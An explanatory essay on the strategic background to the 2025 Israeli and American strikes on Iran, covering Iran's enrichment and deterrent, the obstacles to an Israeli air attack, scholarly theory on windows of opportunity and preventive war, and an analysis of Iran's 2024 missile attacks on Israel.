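# How the 2024 Israel–Iran exchanges and the weakening of Hezbollah opened a window for the 2025 strikes on Iran

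## What held Israel back before 2024

On June 13, 2025, Israel began an air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, missile bases and military commanders, and nine days later American bombers joined in. Governments led by Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister for most of the time since 2009, had threatened several times to destroy Iran's nuclear programme or set it back by force. Netanyahu had warned about the programme for more than three decades, according to Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran*. At the United Nations in 2012, he held up a cartoon of a bomb to show how far Iran had come in enriching uranium for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Israeli Attack on Iran* (2025) notes that Israel had destroyed an Iraqi nuclear facility in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Both were preventive strikes, meant to stop a danger that might arise later, rather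 than pre-emptive strikes against an imminent attack.

Iran has always maintained that its programme is civilian. Israeli leaders did not believe this, though they disagreed about how bad an Iranian bomb would be. In *Israel*, a study for Congress of a possible strike, Zanotti, Katzman and colleagues (2012) wrote that Netanyahu spoke of annihilation, while his defence minister, Ehud Barak, generally avoided calling the threat existential. Even officials who avoided that word thought the risk unacceptable, partly because Iran's allies might attack Israel more freely if a nuclear power backed them. In the meantime, Israel apparently relied on sabotage, cyberattacks and the assassination of scientists, which delayed the programme without stopping it.

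### Enrichment and the nuclear threshold

Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, readily sustains the chain reaction that a bomb needs, and it makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, some research reactors use uranium enriched to 20 percent, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent.

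Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in a bomb, even though 60 is only two thirds of 90. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make those seven 60 percent of what remains, centrifuges have to remove roughly 988 of the others. To reach 90 percent, they have to remove about four more. (Real centrifuges also lose some of the uranium-235, but the proportions are similar.) The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated the work for Iran's own stockpile in separative work units, which combine the number of centrifuges, their running time and their separating power. Producing the 60 percent material had taken about 55,330 units, and raising it to 90 percent would take 564.

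Specialists disagree about whether 60 percent enriched uranium could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, called Iran's stock usable in a weapon as it was, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* takes the same view. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that the material could not make a useful explosive and that Iran chose the level to send a political message. For a government deciding whether to attack, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because SIPRI too calls the step from 60 percent to weapons grade very short.

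The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran to a small stock of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. Under the deal, Iran's declared plants would have needed at least a year to produce enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. Iran started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, according to CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*. By November 2023 it held 128.3 kilograms at that level, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures reported in *UN Agency Report Says Iran Has Further Increased its Uranium Stockpile* (Liechtenstein, 2023). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* estimated that this was enough for about three weapons if enriched further.

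Building a bomb would have taken Iran longer than producing the uranium for it, according to American estimates collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2023). A State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran could produce the uranium for a first weapon in as little as one week, and a year later General Mark Milley estimated 10 to 15 days. Milley said that making an actual weapon would take several months, while the State Department estimated that the remaining steps would take about a year. American intelligence also judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 and had not restarted it.

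A state in this position, without a nuclear weapon but able to build one soon after deciding to, is called a threshold state. Eric Brewer, a former counterproliferation director at the US National Security Council, points out in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) that the term has no agreed technical definition, and he uses it as shorthand for an advanced capability. He stresses that Iran reached this position deliberately. It was hedging, which means developing the ability to build a weapon while putting off the decision to build one.

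### Iran's three-part deterrent

Hedging leaves a state vulnerable because its enemies have more reason to attack as it gets closer to a bomb, but it cannot threaten them with a bomb until it has one. Brewer describes three things Iran relied on to protect itself in the meantime.

One thing that held Israel back was Iran's network of allied armed groups. The best armed was Hezbollah, a Shiite political party and militia in Lebanon, on Israel's northern border. Others included Hamas in Gaza, the Houthis in Yemen, and militias in Iraq and Syria. Iran supported them largely through the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army. The Corps answers to Iran's supreme leader and also controls the country's ballistic missiles. The allied groups let Iran hurt its enemies far from its own borders while denying responsibility. Brewer calls Hezbollah the lynchpin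 of the network, and Iran tried to keep it in reserve in case Iran itself was attacked.

Iran's own missiles also held Israel back. In 2012, most of them could not reach Israel. Zanotti and colleagues cite estimates that Iran had between 25 and somewhat more than 100 Shahab-3 missiles that could, and fewer than 50 launchers for them. Iran later expanded this force and added cruise missiles and attack drones.

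The remaining part of Iran's deterrent was the option of building a bomb. An attacker risked prompting Iran to build the weapon that the attack was meant to prevent. Before the war that began in 2023, Iranian officials left this threat implicit and often cited a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Scholars disagree about how well such an option deters attack. Brewer contrasts Matthew Fuhrmann, who argues that it can work if the state can make bomb material, has a great deal at stake and is not unambiguously building a weapon, with sceptics such as Kenneth Waltz, who thought it a shaky deterrent at best. Israel wanted to destroy Iran's option of building a bomb, so the option itself depended on Iran's allied groups and missiles for protection.

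Israelis took the threat of retaliation seriously. In early 2012, one Israeli report estimated that hostile forces from Iran to Gaza had about 200,000 rockets and missiles. About a quarter of Israel's population had no ready access to a shelter. Barak suggested that a war would cause about 500 casualties if people stayed indoors, but 60 percent of Israelis told pollsters that they did not believe him, while 25 percent said they did.

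### The obstacles to an air attack

In January 2012 Barak named three conditions for an attack on Iran. Israel had to be able to do serious damage and withstand the retaliation, it needed open or tacit support, particularly from America, and it had to have run out of alternatives. The first condition was in doubt even without taking Iran's missiles into account.

Israeli aircraft had to cross Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Syria or Turkey to reach Iran, and they could not make the trip without refuelling. A 2009 study by Abdullah Toukan and Anthony Cordesman, summarised by Zanotti and colleagues, estimated that a raid on Natanz, Isfahan and Arak would take about 90 fighters, including all 25 of Israel's most capable F-15Is, and the equivalent of 12 tankers. Published inventories listed only nine Israeli tankers, although Israeli reports suggested that Israel was converting old airliners into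 more. Several analysts thought that reaching all the critical sites would require hundreds of sorties over weeks, but one American analyst doubted that Israel would get more than a single wave through. If both judgments were right, Israel could attack some of the critical sites but not all of them.

Iran's air defences were a smaller worry in 2012 than they later became. They were mostly American Hawk missiles from before the 1979 revolution and old Soviet systems, though some analysts thought a modern network controlled them. Planners feared that Iran would acquire the S-300, a Russian long-range surface-to-air missile system that would have raised Israeli losses considerably, and Iran later did acquire it. CSIS's *What to Know About the Israeli Strike on Iran* still counted one version, the S-300PMU-2, among Iran's formidable defences in 2025, even after Israel had shown it could overcome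 them.

The depth of the enrichment plants was harder to overcome. The main centrifuge hall at Natanz is underground, beneath reinforced concrete. Israel's American-made GBU-28 bombs could reach it, and planners thought one or two would break the roof. Fordow is inside a mountain, at a reported depth of 295 feet. Israel's bombs could perhaps close its entrances or cut its power, and some analysts hoped that the shock would wreck the delicate centrifuges. The United States had a much heavier bomb for such targets, the GBU-57, and the B-2 bombers to drop it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes reports that Israeli officials may have sought direct American involvement with weapons of this kind.

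Fordow also limited how long Israel could wait to strike. In November 2011 Barak warned that within nine months Iran might enter what he called a "zone of immunity", with its programme spread over so many protected sites that an Israeli strike could no longer stop it. The American military, which had heavier weapons, reportedly doubted that this point was so near. Nobody promised that a strike would stop the programme permanently. Israeli estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to five years or more, and General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking American officer, guessed a couple of years. A former US official told Zanotti and colleagues that Iran could probably rebuild most of its centrifuge workshops within six months.

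American opposition added to these obstacles. Israel bought most of its combat aircraft and heavy bombs from the United States, and Iranian retaliation could have fallen on American troops in the region. Dempsey said publicly in February 2012 that an attack would not be prudent at that point. President Obama said he would prevent Iran from getting a bomb, but he did not accept Netanyahu's position that the mere capability to build one justified an attack. Ilan Goldenberg, who followed the issue at the Pentagon, told Michigan Public that US policy for 20 years was to assure Israel that America could do the job better and would if necessary, while telling Israel not to act. American backing also seems to have mattered to Israeli voters. In a February 2012 poll, they opposed a strike without US cooperation by 63 percent to 31 and supported one with it by 62 to 34.

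### The debate of 2010 to 2012

These doubts had already divided the Israeli leadership. At the end of a ministerial meeting in 2010, Netanyahu and Barak ordered the army onto its highest alert for a possible strike on Iran, according to a television documentary broadcast two years later. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012) relates that the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, reportedly objected that the army was not ready, and the head of the Mossad intelligence service, Meir Dagan, that only the security cabinet could authorise a step that might lead to war. It is uncertain how close Israel came to a strike. Global Issues' *Netanyahu's 2010 Order Was Not a Move to War on Iran* (2012) argues from the same documentary that nobody in the room thought Netanyahu had decided on war. Ashkenazi and Dagan left office in early 2011, and Dagan said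 afterwards that the two of them and Yuval Diskin, head of the domestic security service, had been able to block "any dangerous adventure". The new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, reportedly also thought the time had not come, and two of the most hardline ministers, Benny Begin and Moshe Ya'alon, opposed an attack in late 2011 because they feared the retaliation. In March 2012 an Israeli journalist counted eight ministers leaning towards a strike and six against, but the security cabinet had yet to hold a decisive meeting. Eran Lerman, Israel's deputy national security adviser from 2009 to 2015, concludes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Project?* (2025) that the security professionals' reservations and American objections together blocked Netanyahu's push for a strike.

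The 2015 nuclear deal then removed much of the urgency. Israel could have used the time to prepare, but by Lerman's account it directed its resources to other missions, and continued to do so for a while after Trump abandoned the deal. Some of the weakness that held Israel back therefore resulted from its own choices.

### October 7 and the regional war

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israel invaded Gaza in response. The evidence suggests Iran did not direct Hamas's attack, though some senior Iranian officials may have had a general idea that it was coming. Iran's other allies soon joined in. Hezbollah fired into Israel from Lebanon, the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea, and militias in Iraq and Syria attacked American forces more than 170 times by early February 2024. Brewer argues that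 for the first six months, Iran's leaders probably thought their deterrent was working. Their allies were harming Israel and the United States, and the fighting stayed away from Iran.

Long before the 2025 strikes, Iran had reached the point Netanyahu warned of at the United Nations, when it would be a few months, possibly a few weeks, from having enough uranium for a first bomb. In March 2022 American officials were talking of one week, but Israel did not attack that year or the next. Earlier deadlines had also passed without an attack. Israel had warned of a "point of no return" before it warned of a "zone of immunity", and some observers had always thought such phrases were meant to frighten Iran and hurry Washington. That reading is hard to reconcile with June 2025, when Israel carried out the threat more than a decade after Barak had said that time was running out, still without a bomb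 of its own known to be able to destroy Fordow.

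## What a window for attack is, and how resolve differs from cost

A window of opportunity is a period in which an attack costs the attacker less, or is more likely to succeed, than before or after it. For the state exposed to attack, the same period is a window of vulnerability. The attacker faces a closing window if it expects the period to end soon, after which an attack would cost more or be less likely to succeed. Barak described a closing window in 2011 when he warned that Iran might soon enter a "zone of immunity".

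The terms became common late in the Cold War, when some American analysts feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* observed that these analysts quickly went from a Western "window of vulnerability" to a Soviet "window of opportunity", though they could cite no Soviet authority for either. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, used Soviet archives to show that the Soviet Union could not have carried out a successful first strike and that American estimates had exaggerated the accuracy of its missiles and the strength of its silos. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality", but leaders act on the windows they believe in.

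Scholars also differ over how much the word "window" covers. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, reserves it for periods when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. Richard Ned Lebow asked in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) whether states really attack when they have a window, and Van Evera counts him among the sceptics. But Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), pointed out that Lebow's comparison dealt more with states that had a military advantage than with states that expected to lose one. A state whose advantage will last can attack just as easily next year, so we can infer little from its restraint about how it would behave if it expected to lose that advantage.

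### How a shift in power can lead to war

A state fights a preventive war, as Levy defines it in *Preventive War*, to stop a rival from gaining power at its expense. Its leaders fear that they will later have to bargain from weakness or fight on worse terms, and conclude that war is "better now than later". Levy adds that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it takes the rival across an important threshold, and his clearest example is the nuclear threshold.

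It isn't obvious why the two states can't make a deal instead. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how scholars since the mid-1990s have come to see war as a failure of bargaining, because it leaves both sides worse off than agreements they could have reached without fighting. Levy credits James Fearon and Robert Powell with formalising one reason bargaining fails, called the commitment problem.

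Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute a territory worth 100 and that a war would cost each of them 10. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning today, so war is worth 60 to it and 20 to its rival. Both would do better by splitting the territory 65 to 35. But the rival is growing, and in a few years it will have the 70 percent chance. War will then be worth 60 to the rival, so it will leave the other side no more than 40, whatever it promised earlier. The state that is stronger today can foresee this, so it prefers a war worth 60 now to a promise of 65 that it won't be able to enforce, even if the rival makes that promise sincerely.

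Van Evera gives the example of Palestine in the 1930s, where Arab leaders doubted any settlement with the Zionists partly because they expected the Zionists to break it once they had grown in numbers and power. An agreement can avoid this problem if it freezes the balance of power, as limits on uranium enrichment are meant to do. Van Evera thinks this is rarely possible, because most shifts in power come from forces that diplomacy can't control.

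Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is his most striking case. Japan had a brief naval advantage in the Pacific, which American shipbuilding would erase between 1942 and 1944. In July 1941 the United States also cut off oil to Japan, which had stocks for two years at most. Japan's leaders believed they would have to fight sooner or later, so they chose to attack while they still had fuel, even though the United States had ten times their industrial power. They were in such a hurry that their top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

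The United States had a window a decade later but did not use it for war. Between 1950 and 1954 it more than tripled its defence spending, from $13.1 billion to $46.6 billion, and gained a temporary superiority over the Soviet Union. American policy became bolder from Berlin to Indochina, and in September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war at the best available moment. Van Evera suggests that the United States held back because its leaders expected a war to be very costly and their allies to disapprove. They also expected their superiority to give way to parity rather than inferiority, and Soviet policy seemed less threatening after Stalin's death.

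Van Evera concedes that his theory failed this test, at least in its prediction of war. Levy notes that Britain also did not fight the United States when American power overtook its own at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. Van Evera did not run the broadest test of his theory, which is whether wars are more common where windows are larger, because it would have required an enormous amount of data. His cases are good evidence that leaders think about windows and become bolder when they see one, but much weaker evidence about how often a window ends in war.

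### Prevention, pre-emption and the "last window" in law

Israel's raids on nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria were preventive, but Levy classes its 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive, because Israel feared an imminent attack and hoped to gain by moving first. A government that pre-empts would often prefer no war, while one that acts preventively wants to fight now to avoid a worse war later. Van Evera points out that better warning of attacks can calm a government that fears being surprised, but does nothing to calm one that fears a rival will become stronger than it is.

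International lawyers disagree about how far ahead of an attack a state may act. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A looser standard, taken from the nineteenth-century *Caroline* case, also covers an attack so close that it leaves no time for deliberation. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt would drop the requirement that the attack be close in time and allow a state to strike at its last chance to defend itself effectively, if the other side is able to attack and has decided to.

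Israel used similar language in a letter to the Security Council after its June 2025 attack, saying it had acted as a last resort during the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting the bomb. Schmitt defended the attack on this basis. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* replies that only Britain, the United States, Australia and now probably Israel accept this test, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement insist on a restrictive reading of Article 51. The movement's 2019 statement, quoted in the post, does not name the test, but its reading of Article 51 would rule it out.

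The post's other objection is that the test is too flexible. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that a strike was merely preventive, and unlawful, if the other side could not yet mount an attack. In 2025 no state claimed that Iran already had a nuclear weapon, and he argued that it was enough for Iran to be likely to acquire one soon, especially if it could then hide the weapon underground. This substantially changes the test without specifying how soon, and brings it very close to the preventive logic he had excluded.

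Attacking may become easier or less risky for reasons unrelated to how close the danger is, so a good opportunity to attack is not necessarily the last chance for self-defence. A government that wants to use the opportunity has an obvious motive to describe it as its last chance. Patrick Sullivan, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, doubted that Israel had quite reached the point of last resort, because another round of American-led talks with Iran was due that weekend.

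### A rule for deciding when to strike

Before a limited strike on a rival that is about to cross a military threshold, Levy argues, a government has to consider how likely the rival is to respond and at what cost, whether the strike would work, and how long the rival would need to rebuild. With two additions, the attacker's relations with its allies and its alternatives to striking now, these considerations fit into a simple rule. A government strikes now if

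**pB − k(A + R + P) > W**

On the left, B is the stakes, meaning how much the government believes it gains by striking or loses by not striking. B depends partly on how long the rival needs to rebuild, because a six-month delay is worth less than a ten-year one. The chance of success is p, so pB is the government's expected gain.

The attacker's costs have three parts. A is the cost of access, the expected losses in reaching and hitting the targets. R is the cost of retaliation, the expected damage when the target and its allies respond. P is the political cost, what the attacker expects to lose with its own allies. The political cost can be decisive. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 without foreseeing how strongly the United States would object, and Van Evera is sure that they would not have gone to war had they known.

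Resolve is how much cost a government will bear for a given gain. The rule represents it with k, the weight the government gives to its costs, so a smaller k means more resolve. W is the value of waiting, which includes the option of attacking later and the chance that talks or sabotage will remove the danger. W is zero when waiting is no better than leaving the danger in place.

The numbers in this table are invented, and W is zero throughout.

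| Situation | p | B | k | A | R | P | pB − k(A + R + P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly attack | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 60 | 25 | −50 |
| Cheaper attack, likelier to succeed | 0.7 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 10 | +35 |
| Costly attack, more resolve | 0.5 | 100 | 0.4 | 15 | 60 | 25 | +10 |
| Costly attack, higher stakes | 0.5 | 250 | 1 | 15 | 60 | 25 | +25 |

In the costly case, the government expects to gain 50 and lose 100, so it does not strike. When the attack becomes less costly and more likely to succeed, it expects to gain 70 and lose 35, so it strikes. No single change would have been enough. If only the cost of retaliation fell, from 60 to 20, the government would still expect a net loss of 10, and the other changes would do even less on their own. But the same fall in retaliation, combined with the better chance of success, gives a net gain of 10. A government may therefore hold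 back for years while one obstacle after another shrinks, then attack after a change that looks minor by itself.

The costs can also fall for different reasons. In the journal Survival, Dana Allin and Jonathan Stevenson identify two windows behind Israel's strikes on Iran: Israel's strategic superiority at the time and an American president disinclined to stop it. Military superiority mainly lowers A and R, while a permissive ally lowers P.

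Waiting can be better than attacking, even when the attack is promising. Take the attack worth 35, and suppose that talks have a 20 percent chance of removing the danger within a year. If the talks fail, the government can still attack on today's terms. Waiting is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 35, or 48, so the government should wait. Now suppose that the target will repair its defences within the year, and that an attack will no longer be worthwhile. If the talks fail, the government is left with nothing, so waiting is worth only 20. The government should now strike immediately, even though the value of attacking today and the chance that talks succeed are unchanged. A government therefore has more reason to attack when its advantage is about to end than when it will last.

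The rule treats a government as one person, although the Israeli leadership was split between 2010 and 2012. It also leaves out leaders' private interests. Levy notes that politicians suffer the consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which gives them a reason to wait that their country doesn't share. All the values are the government's own estimates, so a government that misjudges them can attack when it should not. Van Evera thinks that many, perhaps most, preventive wars were disasters for the states that began them.

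### Telling resolve from cost

We cannot tell from an attack alone which change produced it. Three of the four governments in the table launch the same air raid, one because its costs fell and its chances improved, one because its resolve grew and one because its stakes rose. Levy describes a similar difficulty in telling preventive from pre-emptive motives, since either can lead to the same behaviour. He concludes that historians have to look at what decision makers wanted.

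Resolve and stakes are especially hard to separate. When W is zero, cutting k from 1 to 0.4 has the same effect on the decision as raising B from 100 to 250, whatever the costs of the attack, so even a perfect record of those costs would not show which had changed. The government's decisions about other matters might. A government that has become more willing to bear costs in general should also take more risks elsewhere, whereas one that has come to fear a particular weapons programme should change its behaviour mainly towards that programme.

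The order of events helps show whether a government attacked because its resolve grew or because the expected costs fell. If it attacks while the expected costs are still high, its resolve or its stakes have probably grown. If it holds back for years, with much the same leaders and aims, and attacks soon after the costs fall, the lower costs are the more likely explanation. A later rise in costs offers another test, since a government that was only waiting for costs to fall should then become cautious.

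Van Evera uses this kind of reasoning in his study of Nazi Germany. Hitler's stated aim was to conquer land in the east, and he had no comparable ambition in the west. Yet he talked of peace while Britain and France were stronger, and in 1940 he attacked France before the Soviet Union. In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany, but in 1937 and 1938 Germany spent about twice as much as they did. Van Evera concludes that windows explain the order of Hitler's wars better than his ideology does. Since Hitler's aims changed much less than the military balance, the case is fairly good evidence that falling costs can lead to an attack even if resolve does not grow.

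Private discussions are usually better evidence than speeches, but leaders use them to persuade people too. Much of what Hitler said about favourable moments was meant to win over sceptical generals. Comparing officials within one government is a more demanding test. If falling costs drive the decision, the officials who think the window is large should press hardest for action. Van Evera reports this pattern among Americans in the early 1950s.

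Costs and resolve can affect each other, and no amount of documents will fully separate them. A determined government may spend years buying aircraft, winning over its allies or weakening the armed groups that would retaliate. By the time it strikes, the costs of attacking will look low, but they will have fallen partly because of its resolve. Resolve can also change after a disaster. Levy cites psychological research suggesting that people take greater risks to avoid losses, so leaders who think their country's position is deteriorating may accept dangers they would once have refused.

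### Whether unenforced threats lose their credibility

The political scientist Daryl Press argues that others will believe a country's threat if it has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, "even if the country has bluffed in the past" (quoted in Marquez 2014, *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*). A government that has repeatedly threatened to attack without doing so may therefore still be believed. An opinion piece in HuffPost calls Press's view the "current calculus" theory and contrasts it with the "past actions" theory, in which credibility depends on a country's record.

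Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, tested the two theories on the crises of the 1930s. He found that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured those countries, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. Both theories predict this change, because Britain and France were also backing down repeatedly as the balance shifted. Press's case therefore depends on the reasons German leaders gave when they assessed the threats, which he argues concerned current strength and stakes rather than broken promises.

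The other side replies that credibility depends on more than power and interests. *Credibility Matters*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, argues that it depends on perceived resolve as well as perceived capability, so even a very strong country will not be believed if others think it lacks the will to fight. Opponents can count aircraft, but they have to guess at k, and past behaviour is one of the few guides they have. Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, which the joint review *Calculating Credibility* (2006) considered alongside Press's book, makes the related argument that a state caught bluffing finds it harder to make others believe it in later disputes, which gives states a reason not to bluff.

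The two positions can be reconciled because past restraint is evidence about resolve, but only relative to the costs at the time. In the table, the government with k = 1 refuses the costly attack and carries out the less costly one. An opponent who saw only the refusal could reasonably conclude that k was above 0.5, since any smaller value would have produced a strike, but not that the government would never attack. That mistake would be dangerous if the opponent's defences were weakening, because the government might become willing to strike without becoming any more resolute.

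An attack made when costs are low does little to show that the attacker would accept high ones. It may still frighten other governments, or persuade them to arm before their own defences weaken. Levy thought both effects were possible and noted that nobody had yet studied when to expect each.

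## Retaliation from Iran: the missile attacks of April and October 2024

Before April 2024, Iran had never fired missiles at Israel from Iranian territory, so Israel had to guess how much damage they could do. It relied on counts of missiles and launchers and on Iran's claims about accuracy. Iran then attacked twice within six months, and outside analysts used videos, press reports and satellite images to estimate how many missiles had failed, how many had got through and how far from their targets those had landed.

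### The attack of April 13–14

On April 1, 2024, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus, killing seven Revolutionary Guard Corps officials, including a senior general. Israeli officials warned that they would respond to any retaliation with a stronger attack, but Iran retaliated anyway. As Brewer recounts in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran's top general said the aim was to establish a "new equation", under which Iran would respond whenever Israel attacked its interests.

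On the night of April 13, Iran launched more than 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to *The Israel–Iran War* from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank. The drones take hours to reach Israel, and cruise missiles fly like small pilotless jets. Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop because a rocket carries the warhead above the atmosphere, from which it falls on its target at several times the speed of sound. FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) says the scale of the attack surprised American and allied planners, though they still blunted it.

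Aircraft from Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan shot down essentially all the drones. American officials told ABC News that about half of the ballistic missiles failed to launch, failed in flight or crashed on the way. Fetter and Wright (2025) use that figure in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* to estimate that 50 to 70 ballistic missiles threatened Israel. Nine or ten hit the ground there: four or five at Nevatim air base, four at Ramon air base and one near a radar site in the north. On that estimate, the defences stopped 80 to 87 percent of the missiles that reached them. Israel's Arrow interceptors shot down most of these, and two American destroyers shot down between four and six.

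Israel said it had intercepted 99 percent of the attack, a figure that probably counted the drones and the missiles that failed on their own. The lower estimate is more useful for judging how Israel would cope with ballistic missiles, but it depends heavily on the American figure for how many missiles failed. If only a tenth of 120 missiles had failed, the defences would have faced 108 and stopped about 91 percent of them.

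The missiles did minor damage to the bases, and falling debris seriously injured a young girl. Iran had given the defenders time to prepare by signalling the attack publicly and privately and sending the slow drones first. Its foreign minister said neighbouring countries had 72 hours' notice, though accounts of the warning differ.

Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, apparently because its leaders feared that Israel would retaliate against the nuclear programme. In the following days, the officer in charge of defending those sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them, which made the threat to build a bomb explicit. Israel's reply on April 19 was small, and Brewer thinks Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

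### The attack of October 1

The "new equation" did not last. In July Israel killed Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in Tehran, and in September it killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in Beirut. On October 1 Iran attacked Israel again, this time with only ballistic missiles. It reportedly alerted Arab governments just a few hours beforehand. American and Israeli intelligence agencies still anticipated the attack, but the defenders did not have the hours of warning that the slower drones had given them in April.

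American and Iranian officials said that Iran fired about 200 missiles, while Israel counted about 180. *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, says the missing 20 probably failed before Israeli radars could detect them. American satellites can detect a missile within seconds of launch, whereas the radars see it only once it has climbed high enough. Videos of 45 or 46 of the launches show four failures, which is close to the 10 percent failure rate implied by the gap between the two counts.

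The improvement since April probably came about because Iran, which had relied heavily on older liquid-fuelled missiles in April, used more of its newer solid-fuelled ones in October. The failure of half the missiles in April was therefore no longer a good guide to how Iran's missiles would perform by October.

About 45 missiles hit the ground in October, compared with nine or ten in April. At least 32 landed at the Nevatim air base and three at the Tel Nof air base. Others fell in and around Tel Aviv, where Mossad headquarters was a likely target. One damaged about 100 homes in the town of Hod Hasharon. Israelis filed some 2,500 damage claims totaling about $50 million. Most people had taken shelter, so there were very few serious injuries. Debris killed a Palestinian man in the West Bank.

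Knights and Dent (2024), in *Israel's Missile Defense Performance*, put the interception rate at around three quarters, which is consistent with 45 impacts from 180 missiles. But the rate varied by location. Fetter and Wright estimate that 50 to 65 missiles threatened the Tel Aviv area and that at least nine or ten landed there, so the defences stopped at most 80 to 86 percent. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* repeats the calculation and finds a rate of about 80 percent around Tel Aviv but only 65 percent at Nevatim.

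Israel may have let some missiles through at Nevatim on purpose, because an air base is mostly open ground and repairing a taxiway costs less than an interceptor. Too many missiles may also have arrived at once to intercept, since Iran aimed about half of the salvo at this base. The explanations overlap, because a defender with plenty of interceptors would have less reason to hold them back. In either case, concentrating the attack got more missiles through.

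### How far the missiles missed

Israel's F-35 fighters are based at Nevatim, so hitting them might have reduced Israel's ability to strike back. But Brumfiel (2024) reported in *Satellite images show dozens of Iranian missiles struck near Israeli air base* that Israel had lost no fighters and that the base was still operating.

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the missiles land. Iran claims a CEP of 50 metres for the Emad, the main missile it used in April. Researchers at the James Martin Center in California measured how far the April missiles landed from Nevatim's hangars and calculated a CEP of about 1.2 kilometres, according to ABC News' *As Iran threatens Israel, the danger of Tehran's long-vaunted missile program remains in question*. Analysts had previously assumed 500 metres.

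For the October attack, Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *Nevatim Strike* (2024) estimates a CEP of 800 to 900 metres. Nobody outside Iran knows exactly what the missiles were aimed at, so the estimate relies on targets guessed from the pattern of craters. The other guesses tried all gave a CEP of at least 500 metres. The April figure was calculated with a different method, so the two figures do not prove that accuracy improved.

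A missile of this kind has to hit a hardened aircraft shelter directly to destroy it. If the shelter has a radius r, the chance that one missile does so is

**1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)**

The shelters at Nevatim have a radius of about 10 metres. With a CEP of 908 metres, the analyst's main estimate, one missile has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of hitting a particular shelter. With a CEP of 500 metres, the chance is about 1 in 3,600. If Iran's claim of 50 metres were true, it would be about 1 in 37, and a large salvo could destroy a good part of a squadron. The chance of hitting at least one shelter is higher because Nevatim has many, but Iran could not disable the Israeli air force with a few hundred missiles.

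| | April 13–14 | October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and cruise missiles | about 200 | none |
| Ballistic missiles fired | 110 to 130 | about 200 |
| Ballistic missiles that failed | about half | about a tenth |
| Share stopped by the defences | 80 to 87 percent | at most 80 to 86 percent around Tel Aviv, about 65 percent at Nevatim |
| Ballistic missiles that hit the ground | 9 or 10 | about 45 |
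| Estimated CEP at Nevatim | about 1.2 km | 800 to 900 m |
| Iran's notice to its neighbours | up to 72 hours | a few hours |

### Whether Iran could have done more harm

Most Israelis had doubted Barak's low casualty estimate in 2012, but Iran's two attacks in 2024 directly killed only one person. However, the attacks did not really test whether Iran could hurt Israel badly, because Iran was not trying to cause as many casualties as it could.

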